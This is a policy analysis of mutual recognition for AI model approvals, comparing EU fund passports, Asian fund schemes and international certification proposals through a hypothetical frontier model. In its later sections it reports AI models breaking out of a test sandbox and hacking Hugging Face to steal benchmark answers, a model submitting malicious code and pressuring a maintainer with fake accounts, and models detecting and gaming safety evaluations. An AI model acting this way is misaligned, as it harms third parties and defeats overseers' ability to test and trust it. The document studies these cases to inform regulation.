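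The complaint that state AI laws form a patchwork is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills on many subjects, but the three frontier laws share most of their text, and New York rewrote its law to match California's without Congress requiring it. California's law has applied for less than a year and the other two do not take effect until January 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how much of a burden the overlap is.

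Supporters of state authority point out that states acted when Congress did not. CSIS calls the states test beds. They passed the modest proposals but not the most demanding ones, and drafters of federal bills have borrowed from the results. However, it is hard to compare three similar laws when the same model is released nationwide under all of them. Illinois's audits are the clearest test, but the first are not due until 2028.

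Much of the dispute is about what the states would get in return for giving up their laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but judged it harmful on balance because it would have overridden so many state laws. In a report carried by ArcaMax, Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". That would rule out banning state laws without putting federal protections in their place, but it would allow a bargain like the one of 1996, in which the states stopped reviewing securities that the SEC already regulated. The FRONTIER Act in its current form would offer the states little in return, because it sets no binding safety standards. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE draft would offer more, but neither would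 require the states to give anything up.

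## Recognition between countries with no common court

The European Commission can take a member state to the Court of Justice for unlawfully keeping out foreign funds, and federal courts in the United States settle conflicts between state and federal law. Countries that recognise each other's approvals by international agreement usually have no such court. Two groups of countries in Asia and the Pacific have set up fund passports without a common court, and very few funds are known to have used them.

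### Five members and one fund

The Asia Region Funds Passport covers Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Thailand. It began as an Australian idea in 2009. The members signed a Memorandum of Cooperation in 2016, and the scheme opened in February 2019, according to the Asia Region Funds Passport Joint Committee's *Asia Region Funds Passport Annual Implementation Report 2024-2025* (2025). Singapore helped design it and the Philippines signed an early statement of support, but neither joined.

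A fund's home regulator checks matters such as the manager's finances and track record, then registers the fund as a passport fund. The manager then applies to each host regulator. In New Zealand, the regulator has 15 working days to assess a complete application, and the fund gains entry if the regulator does not respond in that time, according to the Financial Markets Authority's *Guidance for foreign passport fund operators* (2019). Under the passport, the manager does not need a New Zealand licence and is exempt from most of the country's governance rules.

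New Zealand can refuse a fund if it believes the fund is unlikely to comply with New Zealand law, the common passport rules or the law of the fund's home country. It can also refuse a fund in the public interest. UCITS host states have neither power. The applicant pays about NZ$2,100 in fixed fees and levies, plus NZ$178.25 for every hour officials spend on the application.

The New Zealand Government's *Financial Markets Conduct (Asia Region Funds Passport) Regulations 2019* (2019) reprint the memorandum, in the version that applied before some amendments in 2024. It lets a host country apply its own rules on:

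- what investors must be told, and in which language
- who may sell and advertise the fund
- complaints and money laundering
- the appointment of a local agent, or registration as a foreign company.

Home and host regulators both check that a fund obeys the common rules, a job the UCITS directive gives to the home state alone.

The memorandum creates no legally binding rights or obligations, and a member can leave on 28 days' notice, although its commitments continue for funds already registered or on sale. If one member thinks another is breaking its commitments and talks fail, it can give a week's notice and then refuse some or all of the other's funds. The other member can retaliate in the same way. If a member imposes an unjustified extra rule on a foreign manager, the manager's government could respond by refusing that member's funds, but this would not help the manager.

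APEC's *Asia Funds Passport*, a study of the scheme's likely costs and benefits, predicted that the scheme could save Asian investors US$20 billion a year in management costs. One of its examples was Indonesia, which never joined. Funds there cost investors 2.6% of their assets a year, compared with 0.9% for the few EU funds available.

Only one fund has ever registered under the Asia Region Funds Passport, whereas UCITS had about 2,200 cross-border funds at a similar age. The Smartshares NZ Dividend Fund registered in January 2022, and Investment News NZ's *Have funds will travel* reported that Japan was its likely first destination. But the Joint Committee's *Asia Region Funds Passport review* (2023) found that Japan, Australia, New Zealand and Thailand had received no foreign passport funds. Australia and Thailand received no applications in 2025, though a Korean manager, Hana Asset Management,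 was preparing for a possible application.

### Why managers stayed away

The members surveyed their fund industries in late 2022. In Korea, 60 managers replied and only seven were positive about the passport. None of the nine Japanese managers who replied had started to prepare, and they did not expect to take part for at least five years.

Managers and distributors complained about the host countries' rules, language barriers, currency exchange and the difficulty of finding local firms to sell their funds. Many wanted a single disclosure document instead of one for each country. Tax was another concern. Australia's industry association reported that foreigners believed Australian funds faced high withholding taxes, when exemptions and special rates meant little was collected.

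Managers also wanted more countries in the scheme and were in effect waiting for them to join. The Joint Committee asked Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan, but none was interested in joining. They were watching how the passport performed and were in effect waiting for more funds to use it.

Demand for passport funds may simply be low. Korean respondents could not predict whether their customers would want foreign passport funds, because exchange-traded funds were driving growth in their home market. Some New Zealand managers pointed out that the passport competes with an existing recognition scheme between New Zealand and Australia that requires less disclosure. This suggests that recognition by agreement can be useful between two neighbours with similar laws.

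The members have tested one explanation, that the minimum assets under management a manager needs to qualify is too high. Many respondents wanted this threshold lowered, but the Joint Committee reported that an analysis completed in 2026 found this would make only a minor difference in each country.

The survey is weak evidence on the other causes, since it was voluntary and only three Australian managers replied. The lack of a common court was not among the main complaints, and no fund has been in a position to need one. UCITS spread despite similar host rules, so host rules alone cannot explain why the Asian passport failed. The EU also had Luxembourg as a base for cross-border funds and a single market without capital controls.

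The lack of a common authority probably matters more when the rules need to change. When EU host states turned notification into a second approval, the Commission could propose a new law and ministers could adopt it without a unanimous vote. Under the Asian passport, by contrast, any member can block an amendment to the memorandum by declining it.

### A second approval by design

Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand agreed on a separate scheme in 2013, under the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and the Philippines joined in 2021. A handbook from ASEAN (2021) sets out the procedure. The home regulator approves the fund for sale at home and certifies that it meets common standards. The host regulator then has 21 calendar days from receiving a complete application to decide whether to approve the fund as well, or longer if the fund will be listed on an exchange.

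The host "retains the right to decline", and the handbook's list of reasons is explicitly not exhaustive. The fund must sell through local distributors and accept the jurisdiction of the host's courts. Its prospectus must follow the host's disclosure rules, either through a supplement to the home version or in a separate document. According to SEC Thailand, the country's securities regulator, Thailand also asks for paper application forms, a fact sheet in its own format, a yearly update and a yearly sales report.

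By March 2016, home regulators had recognised 13 funds as meeting the ASEAN standards, and managers had launched five of them in other countries (The Star, *Thirteen funds qualify for Asean collective investment schemes*, 2016). These numbers are small and old, but the Asia Region passport has not matched them, even though its procedure looks easier on paper.

| | UCITS since 2011 | Asia Region Funds Passport | ASEAN scheme |
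|---|---|---|---|
| Members | All EU member states | Five | Four |
| Host's decision before sales begin | None | Up to 15 working days, with a power to refuse | Up to 21 calendar days, approval required |
| Disclosure to investors | Common EU documents | Host's rules | Host's rules |
| Known use | 13,663 funds on sale in more than one country in June 2017 | One fund registered by the end of 2025 | 13 funds qualified and five launched abroad by March 2016 |

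Unlike these fund managers, frontier AI developers already have customers in most countries and do not need a local bank to sell their products, so low demand would be less of a problem. The host country's right to refuse could matter more, because a government is more likely to see a national security threat in a powerful AI model than in a dividend fund.

### Certifying countries instead of models

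The best-known plan for international AI approval would not approve models at all. Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. It would work roughly like this:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for how a country should oversee its AI developers.
2. The organisation checks whether each country's laws and regulators meet those standards, and certifies the countries that pass.
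3. Certified countries ban imports of goods from uncertified countries if AI went into making them. They can also stop selling those countries specialised chips and other inputs for AI.

The plan borrows from civil aviation, where a UN agency sets safety standards and audits how each state oversees its airlines. The United States does not let an airline start new US routes if it finds that the airline's home country falls below those standards. Another model is the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

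Certification under this plan would lift a ban on a country's products but, unlike a UCITS authorisation, would not admit any of them to a market. If the United States were certified, France could still test an American model, demand changes to it or keep it out, so the developer might need a separate approval in each of 30 certified countries.

The plan does address how a host state can know that the home authority does its job, a problem that the EU's passports have handled badly. ESMA looked into one Maltese crypto licence only after Malta had issued it. Under jurisdictional certification, outsiders would assess the regulator before anyone relied on its work. The Asia Region passport has a modest version of this. A country can normally join only if bodies such as the International Monetary Fund have found that it broadly follows international principles of fund regulation, and if every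 existing member considers its rules sufficiently equivalent. These checks may have reassured the members, but they did not bring in any funds.

Countries could also combine the two ideas by making certification the entry requirement for a group whose members accept each other's approvals. They would still need a common standard for the models themselves.

Critics can object that the certification plan's trade ban would hurt any country that depends on the banned products. Most frontier models come from the United States and China, so if either stayed uncertified, other countries would have to give up some of the best AI available or abandon the rule. Supporters can reply that developers also need foreign customers, and that a few large markets acting together would be hard to ignore. That reply is more convincing for the EU acting with Japan and India than for any small country.

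The import ban could be very hard to apply. Companies use AI in design, software and logistics, so customs officers would struggle to tell which goods were made with its help. World Trade Organization rules also restrict discrimination between trading partners, with exceptions for health and security. The plan leaves out military AI to make agreement easier, so a government that wanted to avoid inspection could move a project into its defence ministry.

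Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a narrower penalty. An international agency would again certify national systems, but countries without a certificate would lose access only to advanced AI chips. Such a ban would be easier to enforce, because many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies. The United States already controls exports of advanced chips. A chip ban puts little pressure on a country that makes its own. Belfield also conceded that the scheme would make much less sense if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for a dangerous model. He expected the institutions to take years or decades to build.

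Both plans require governments to agree on what good oversight looks like. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the jurisdictions it studied regulate the same four functions in similar terms, but that they diverge "in nearly everything else". They also disagree on which models to regulate. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, 15 use a written description or the type of content a model produces. The other two, the EU and South Korea, use a property of the model itself and a numerical threshold. A model that needs approval in one country might therefore fall outside the rules in another, and that country would have no approval to offer in return.

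### Foreign test results under the AI Act

The AI Act already provides for a limited kind of international recognition. Its preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 127*) allows the EU to accept conformity assessments by foreign bodies that meet the Act's requirements, provided the EU has an agreement with their country. It also urges the Commission to pursue such agreements.

Suppose the EU made a mutual recognition agreement with South Korea. A Korean company that sells software for identifying people from a distance could have a laboratory in Seoul test it against the AI Act, and the EU would treat the result like one from a European notified body. This would save the company some time and travel. But the EU would still set the requirements the laboratory tested against, and it would not recognise a Korean regulator's approval under Korean law.

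Accepting a Korean approval of an AI system would mean accepting Korea's view of how much risk is tolerable. EU states can do this for funds because they wrote the common standard together and one court interprets it for all of them. Governments trust a foreign laboratory's measurements much more easily than a foreign official's judgement.

Letting foreign bodies issue conformity certificates would do little for frontier models. General-purpose models do not go through a conformity assessment, so these bodies would have nothing to certify, and even most high-risk systems need no outside assessment.

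Agreements for other products show both the value of this approach and its limits. The EU and the United States have relied on each other's inspections of medicine factories since 2017, nearly two decades after they first agreed to do so. Each still decides for itself whether a medicine may go on sale. Switzerland lost EU recognition for its medical devices in May 2021, when the EU let that part of their agreement lapse as talks on a wider treaty, including how to settle disputes, collapsed. Swiss manufacturers had to appoint representatives in the EU and relabel their products, although nobody had found anything wrong with the devices.

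### Joint tests by government institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI, and these institutes have cooperated more closely than the regulators have. Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of them in November 2024. In the network's first joint exercise, experts from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. A third exercise, in 2025, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity in AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

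The aim was mainly to learn how to test. Two institutes can ask a model the same questions and get different scores because they gave it different instructions or tools, or graded the answers differently. Until they can explain these differences, a host country has little basis for accepting a foreign score. In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes this work fairly well.

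In late 2024, the British and American institutes came closer to what a passport would need when they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. They tested skills such as hacking and biology and published the results together. But they called their findings preliminary and did not rule on whether either model was safe to release. Neither government had a law requiring such approval, so there was no decision for the other to recognise.

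Most countries lack the capacity to check a foreign institute's work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report by the China-based World Internet Conference with contributors from several continents, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at verifying that companies comply. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, or for controlling how companies deploy their models.

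The report calls for coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". If institutes could supply such evidence, a country could use another's results to decide which tests it still needed to run. That would spare developers some duplicate testing, and each country could still refuse a system.

### The proposals of 2026

Governments have also proposed new international bodies this year, including one that Finland and Norway want to set up to monitor AI. Monitoring could give host countries information that did not come from the developer or its home government, though it would not by itself let a model into any market.

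Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. The name echoes the Financial Stability Board, which Mark Carney chaired before he became Canada's prime minister. The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, reviews how members carry out agreed reforms and makes non-binding recommendations. A similar body for AI could help regulators agree on standards and judge one another's work, but it could not make a country admit a model. The Canadian plan has support outside government. Uuk notes that the open letter urging EU leaders to use all of the AI Act's powers also asked them to back the proposed board.

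The EU is pursuing a global agreement of its own through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, argues that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to happen again. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, the Commission has so far failed to win over President Trump.

The United States has consistently rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI, a position that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, stated to the UN Security Council in September 2025. Without American participation, a certification scheme would have to exclude or exempt most of the leading developers.

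The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, partly because of concern about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss global rules with the new Congress, though she expects it to take time. Congress cannot join an international body by itself, because the president negotiates treaties and two thirds of the Senate must approve them. But it could amend one of the pending federal AI bills to let an American regulator accept foreign test results.

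## A UCITS-style approval applied to a frontier model

The EU has the common court and common legislature that the Asian fund passports lack, so a passport for AI models could be built there more easily than anywhere else. The following invented example assumes that the EU has applied the fund procedure in use since 2011 to frontier models, and that national authorities do the work the AI Office does now. An American developer, Northfield, wants to sell a model called Tern in all 27 member states. It picks Finland as its home state, so the other 26 are host states.

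1. Application: Northfield applies to the Finnish authority. A fund would submit its rules, its management company and its depositary for approval. Northfield submits a description of Tern's permitted uses and safeguards, evidence about the company itself, and the name of an outside evaluator that will check its tests.
2. Home evaluation: The authority and the evaluator test Tern for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably it follows instructions. Finland then authorises it, with conditions.
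3. Notification: Northfield writes a separate letter for each host, as funds do, according to Irish Funds' *EU Passporting & Regulatory Developments Impacting Fund Distribution*. Finland has ten working days to forward the files, and each host has at most five more to confirm that it can read them. Northfield may start selling as soon as Finland tells it that the files have gone out.
4. Sale: Italy requires parental consent for children under 14, and France wants to see some of the advertisements.
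5. Update: Six weeks later, Northfield wants to let Tern browse the web. If this changes the information in its letters, it must give Finland and the hosts a month's notice.
6. Incident: In the fourth month, criminals use Tern to break into a Spanish hospital's computers. Spain wants Tern off its market, while Finland thinks a better filter would be enough.

Legislators could copy the notification step almost word for word. What happens after it depends on what the hosts may demand.

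### Four kinds of add-on rule

| Add-on rule | Example | Can Northfield comply in one country only? |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and fees | A translated summary, an annual charge | Yes |
| Rules on use and sale | Age checks, advertising limits, a ban on use in courts | Usually |
| Demands on the model itself | An extra evaluation, changed safeguards | With a separate filter, yes; with retraining, only by keeping a separate version |
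| Power to suspend | An order to block access | Yes, but a large country's order may lead to changes everywhere |

Based on the European Commission's 2018 estimate of what a fund spends each year in a host state, paperwork and fees in 26 host states would cost Northfield between €215,000 and €367,000 a year, which is very little for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The greater risk is that a host regulator might delay sales until it is satisfied with the paperwork, as host regulators did with funds before 2011.

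Northfield can also follow most rules on use and sale country by country. It knows roughly where its users are, so it can require parental consent for teenagers in Italy but not in Denmark. A ban on AI in courtrooms applies to the courts and does not require any change to Tern. Some local rules will still affect users in other countries, because one version of a product is simpler to run than several. After the Italian order, for example, OpenAI introduced a form for objecting to the use of personal data and made it available to people across Europe.

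A host state's demands on the model itself are harder to confine to that state. Suppose Hungary asks for an extra evaluation in Hungarian. Northfield can run it without changing the model, but if it shows that Tern will explain in Hungarian how to make a nerve agent, the risk extends to all 27 states and Finland has to reconsider the authorisation that covers them.

When a safeguard is changed, it matters where it sits. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's actions. OpenAI (2026) left such filters off for an internal hacking test, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a British government test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model without the usual cyber safeguards. If developers can switch filters off for a test, they can probably tighten them for one country.

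Other safeguards come from training and are part of the model's weights. To change those for Hungary, Northfield must either retrain Tern for everyone or maintain a second version. The second version might behave differently in untested ways, so Finland would have to evaluate it too. Hosts could also make incompatible demands. One might want Tern to refuse every question about breaking into computers, while another might want it to answer such questions because local security firms use it to find their own weak points.

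Northfield can easily obey an order to suspend Tern in Spain, since it can block Spanish users within hours. But the matter may spread beyond Spain, as happened after Italy blocked ChatGPT. The suspension also protects Tern's Spanish users rather than the Spanish hospital, because the criminals can open an account in Portugal and attack it again.

### The chance that one host objects

Northfield needs to know how likely it is that at least one of the 26 hosts will make a demand on the model itself. If each host has a 5% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that none does is 0.95 multiplied by itself 26 times, or about 26%. The chance of at least one demand is therefore

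1 − 0.95^26 ≈ 74%.

If each host has a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is still about 23%. For Northfield to keep that chance below 10%, each host would have to object to no more than about one release in 250.

These percentages are made up, since nobody has data on how often hosts would object. The assumption that hosts decide independently is also wrong.

Regulators read the same news, so they may object at the same time. Suppose that one release in ten follows a frightening incident and each host then has a 41% chance of making a demand, while for the other nine the chance is 1%. The average is still 5% per host, but the chance of at least one demand falls from 74% to about 31% because the demands are concentrated in fewer releases. For a release that follows a frightening incident, Northfield can expect around eleven demands.

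Hosts also differ in how likely they are to object. If six active authorities each had a 20% chance of objecting and the other twenty never objected, the chance of at least one objection would again be about 74%. In that case the EU could solve most of the problem by reaching an agreement with six governments.

The sum also gives every demand equal weight. Running the same extra test for ten hosts costs Northfield little more than running it for one, but two hosts with incompatible demands could force it to keep separate versions.

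### Six weeks between models

The fund procedure is slow by the standards of AI companies. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 in use by March 2026. By mid-November it had released at least six more models (Opus 4.7, Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2), or about one every six weeks.

Under the two-month review that funds faced before 2011, a host would still have been studying one model when the next appeared. Even a month's notice of changes takes up most of the time between releases. Each release also gives the hosts another chance to object. If each host has a 1% chance of making a demand at each release, the chance of at least one demand over six releases is 79%.

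Requiring a month's notice would be dangerous when a safety fix is urgent. After some incidents with a new model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused its use inside the company and rebuilt the safeguards. If Northfield found that a certain phrase made Tern ignore its filters, it would want to fix this that afternoon, but under a notice rule copied from fund law it would have to wait a month or break the law.

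Thorough testing also takes longer than the gap between models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the outside evaluator's plan to place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Neither project is a release test, and both look at more than one model, so a home authority might need less time. But Finland could hardly evaluate every version of Tern that carefully from scratch.

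### Fund limits and model evaluations

Funds also change after approval. A manager buys and sells every day without the fund needing new authorisation, because the authority approved a set of limits within which the manager may trade. One limit caps the share of a fund's assets that can be invested in a single company. Anyone with a list of the holdings can check this by dividing the value of the holding by the value of the fund, so regulators in Finland and Spain will get the same answer.

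The EU could try the same approach with models by authorising Tern up to a certain level of risk and letting Northfield change it as long as the risk stays below that level. But a model's risk can rise in ways that are hard to foresee. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has suggested testing again when developers add tools such as web search, fine-tune a model for a special field or let it handle longer texts. It also suggests testing again after outside discoveries, because users may learn to get new abilities out of a model its developer has not changed.

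Regulators would also need a test that produces the same result whoever runs it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says that outside assessment is still new and that the few qualified organisations often design their research differently. Regulators in Finland and Spain could therefore both test Tern competently and reach different conclusions.

A harder problem is that models often suspect they are being tested. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in British government testing, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within months.

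*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) shows how a gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use affects a safety limit. If the law allows a model to deceive its users in at most 10% of cases, a model that does so in 5% of tests seems to pass. But if other evidence shows that it deceives 20 percentage points more often in ordinary use, the true rate is 5 + 20 = 25%, which is two and a half times the limit.

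An authority has to measure a model's behaviour in test-like and ordinary conditions separately and compare the two. More runs of the same test would not reveal a gap between them, and neither would a single average across both. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that two models can have the same average while one behaves identically everywhere and the other changes completely outside the test.

The evidence on how much this matters is mixed:

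- *SayDo* (2026) had models control simulated robots in hazardous tasks. One DeepSeek model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. But the suspicion did not seem to influence outcomes systematically, and one model poured a dangerous liquid after reasoning that the right answer might be to refuse.
- In peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, one added sentence telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and its author calls the results very tentative.
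- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite of what a regulator might fear. Six models made the safe choice less often in tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did.

So a host cannot mark down Finland's results by a fixed amount, because the bias may run in either direction and it changes quickly. The Fable experiment's author had written only four days earlier about models that kept cheating even when the test was obvious.

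Developers might not volunteer an estimate of how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much this changed the model's behaviour. A home authority could make that estimate a condition of approval.

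One promising method is to replay real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, takes conversations that people had with an earlier model, removes identifying details and has the new model answer in place of the old one. This makes the test more like ordinary use. But Northfield owns the conversations, so Finland would depend on the company it is judging to supply them, and a first-time developer would have none.

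Evaluations can still show what a model is able to do. If a tester sees Tern build a working cyberattack, Tern can build one, even if it suspected it was being tested. A test is much weaker evidence that a model will not do something, which is mostly what a host wants an authorisation to establish.

### The Hugging Face break-in

A model can cause harm in a country where nobody sells it, and even before anyone sells it anywhere, whereas a fund can lose Polish customers' savings only if someone sells it in Poland.

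In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, in a closed environment whose only connection to the outside was a service for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the exercises, broke in using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, and took the solutions from its production database.

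A week after disclosing the attack, OpenAI said that one of the models was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the prototype was the main driver of the intrusion.

No passport would have covered that model. OpenAI would not have applied to a home authority, so host authorities would have had no file to read and no sales to suspend. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the test, and an authority that had approved it could have withdrawn the approval. But the test ran without the filters that customers get, so a sound approval of the product would have been little guide to what happened.

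Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught the problem, which began much earlier in development. It proposes that outside evaluators work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo sells this kind of work, but the facts of the case support its argument.

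Fund law offers a partial answer, because the home authority approves the management company as well as the fund. Finland could likewise make Tern's authorisation depend on how Northfield runs its internal tests and guards unreleased models. If Northfield broke those conditions, it could lose the right to sell Tern in 27 countries. This would work only on developers that want to sell in Europe.

### Published weights and distant developers

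A fund authority can stop a fund from taking new money, and the depositary still holds the assets. If Northfield publishes Tern's weights, Finland can withdraw the authorisation, but thousands of people will have copies. Northfield can't update those copies either, so the fix for the hospital attack reaches only customers who use its own service.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI expects open-source models to soon reach capabilities comparable to those in the July attack. Publishing such a model is effectively final, so the home authority would need to be much surer before allowing it.

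States could still regulate businesses that run the copies. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registers of frontier models and would require companies to check that a model is registered before they use it. If companies also had to check that a model was authorised, a Spanish bank would have to stop using Tern once its authorisation was withdrawn, but the rule would not stop criminals from using it.

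Most frontier developers, including Northfield, are American or Chinese and could not meet the fund directive's head-office rule, so an AI passport would have to accept a European subsidiary. The Finnish authority would then supervise an office in Helsinki while the engineers, computers and unreleased models stayed in California. The authority could demand access as a condition of approval, but it could not send inspectors to an American data centre without American cooperation.

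### The case for keeping host powers

Host authorities know things about their own countries that a home authority doesn't. Finnish testers may not notice that Tern gives dangerous medical advice in Portuguese slang, or that it repeats a false story about a Bulgarian election. They may not know how Spanish hospitals connect their equipment. A host can also act on complaints from its own residents, who are unlikely to complain to the Finnish authority.

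The stronger argument is that home authorities make mistakes. By 1960, thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects, was on sale in West Germany and many other countries, but the American regulator did not approve it at the time. *Certified Safe* credits the refusal to the medical officer Frances Kelsey and counts 17 abnormal births in the United States, against thousands abroad. The United States would probably have had far more if it had been bound to accept the German decision.

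In theory, a second check can help a great deal. Suppose Finland misses a serious flaw in one model out of ten, and a Spanish check would miss three such flaws out of ten. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the flaw in only 3% of cases.

Further checks bring false alarms. If each of the 26 hosts independently and wrongly objected to 2% of safe models, a safe model would face at least one wrong objection about 41% of the time. If Spain repeats Finland's test, the second test also adds less protection than it seems to, because a model that recognises the test in Finland will probably recognise it in Spain. A second check is most useful when it uses different methods, and one or two good extra checks would provide most of the benefit.

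### Six repairs

A closed list of host powers would address the vagueness that caused problems under the fund directive for decades. The list might include language requirements, age checks, advertising rules, limits on use in certain sectors, fees no higher than the host's costs, and emergency suspension. The home authority would regulate everything else about the model. Such a list could make host countries' demands on the model rare, and the figures above suggest how rare they would need to be. It could not stop a data protection authority or a court from acting under other laws unless the EU amended those laws too.

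Deadlines with deemed consent, where silence counts as acceptance, would stop hosts from delaying a launch by doing nothing. The thalidomide case is a warning against using such deadlines everywhere. Under the American law of 1938, a drug application took effect unless the regulator refused it within 60 days. Kelsey kept the thalidomide application from taking effect by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the clock. Congress later extended the period to 180 days. European regulators did much the same as Kelsey to hold up sound funds.

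Deemed consent, which treats a regulator's missed deadline as approval, is reasonable when a host country is checking an age screen or a translation. It would be reckless for the home country's evaluation, because an overworked regulator in Helsinki could let an untested model into 27 countries by missing a deadline.

Updates need their own timetable. Northfield could make safety fixes at once and tell the authorities the same day, and it could report small changes afterwards. New tools or a large gain in ability would go back to Finland for testing before release. McKernon and colleagues suggest grouping models into families and having developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year, so that the authorities wouldn't need a new file for every minor version. A dishonest developer might label a major change as minor, so the authorities would have to check a sample.

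Joint evaluation does more than any other repair to address the hosts' doubts. Finland, a few hosts and the AI Office would test Tern together before authorisation, so the hosts could raise their questions while the answers could still change the decision. It would also save scarce staff. If a proper assessment took six people four months, as in Apollo's pilot, 26 separate host assessments would need 156 people. Stan reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 in late July.

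Repeated testing carries its own risks. AISI (2026) found that during its hacking tests that summer, Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic says the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which it no longer does, and it reports no real-world harm. Even so, having 26 authorities with uneven skills run their own tests would create more chances for a similar mistake.

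European authorities could build on existing cooperation. AISI published a joint statement with Germany in June 2026 on jointly managing the risks of advanced AI, and has agreed with its Australian counterpart to share research and good practice in evaluation. Neither obliges one side to accept the other's results. A joint team could also all miss the same problem, so each participating host should be able to add some tests of its own and keep them secret from the developer.

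A time-limited emergency suspension would let Spain act on the day of the hospital attack. The GDPR's three-month limit looks too long for a developer that replaces its models every six weeks, because the suspended version could be two generations old before the order expired. Thirty days might be enough for Finland to examine the evidence and for Northfield to fix the filter. If a common body then confirmed the order, it would apply in every state; otherwise it would lapse. The law would also have to stop hosts from issuing one suspension after another on the same evidence. Otherwise, 26 hosts taking turns could keep Tern suspended somewhere for more than two years.

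Binding dispute settlement has to be quick to be useful. Under the AI Act's safeguard procedure, the Commission has six months to decide whether a national ban was justified, which is long enough for about four new models to be released. A panel that ruled within 30 days would need its own technical staff and access to Tern, since lawyers alone could not tell whether Spain or Finland was right about a filter. The losing side could still go to the Court of Justice, but the ruling would have to apply in the meantime.

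The repairs also shift power to the common body that would join the evaluation, confirm suspensions and settle disputes. That body would soon know more about frontier models than most national authorities. Finland would still sign the authorisation, but hosts would increasingly trust the common body's judgement instead of Finland's. The EU might then find it simpler to have one central authority approve models, as it does for most innovative medicines.
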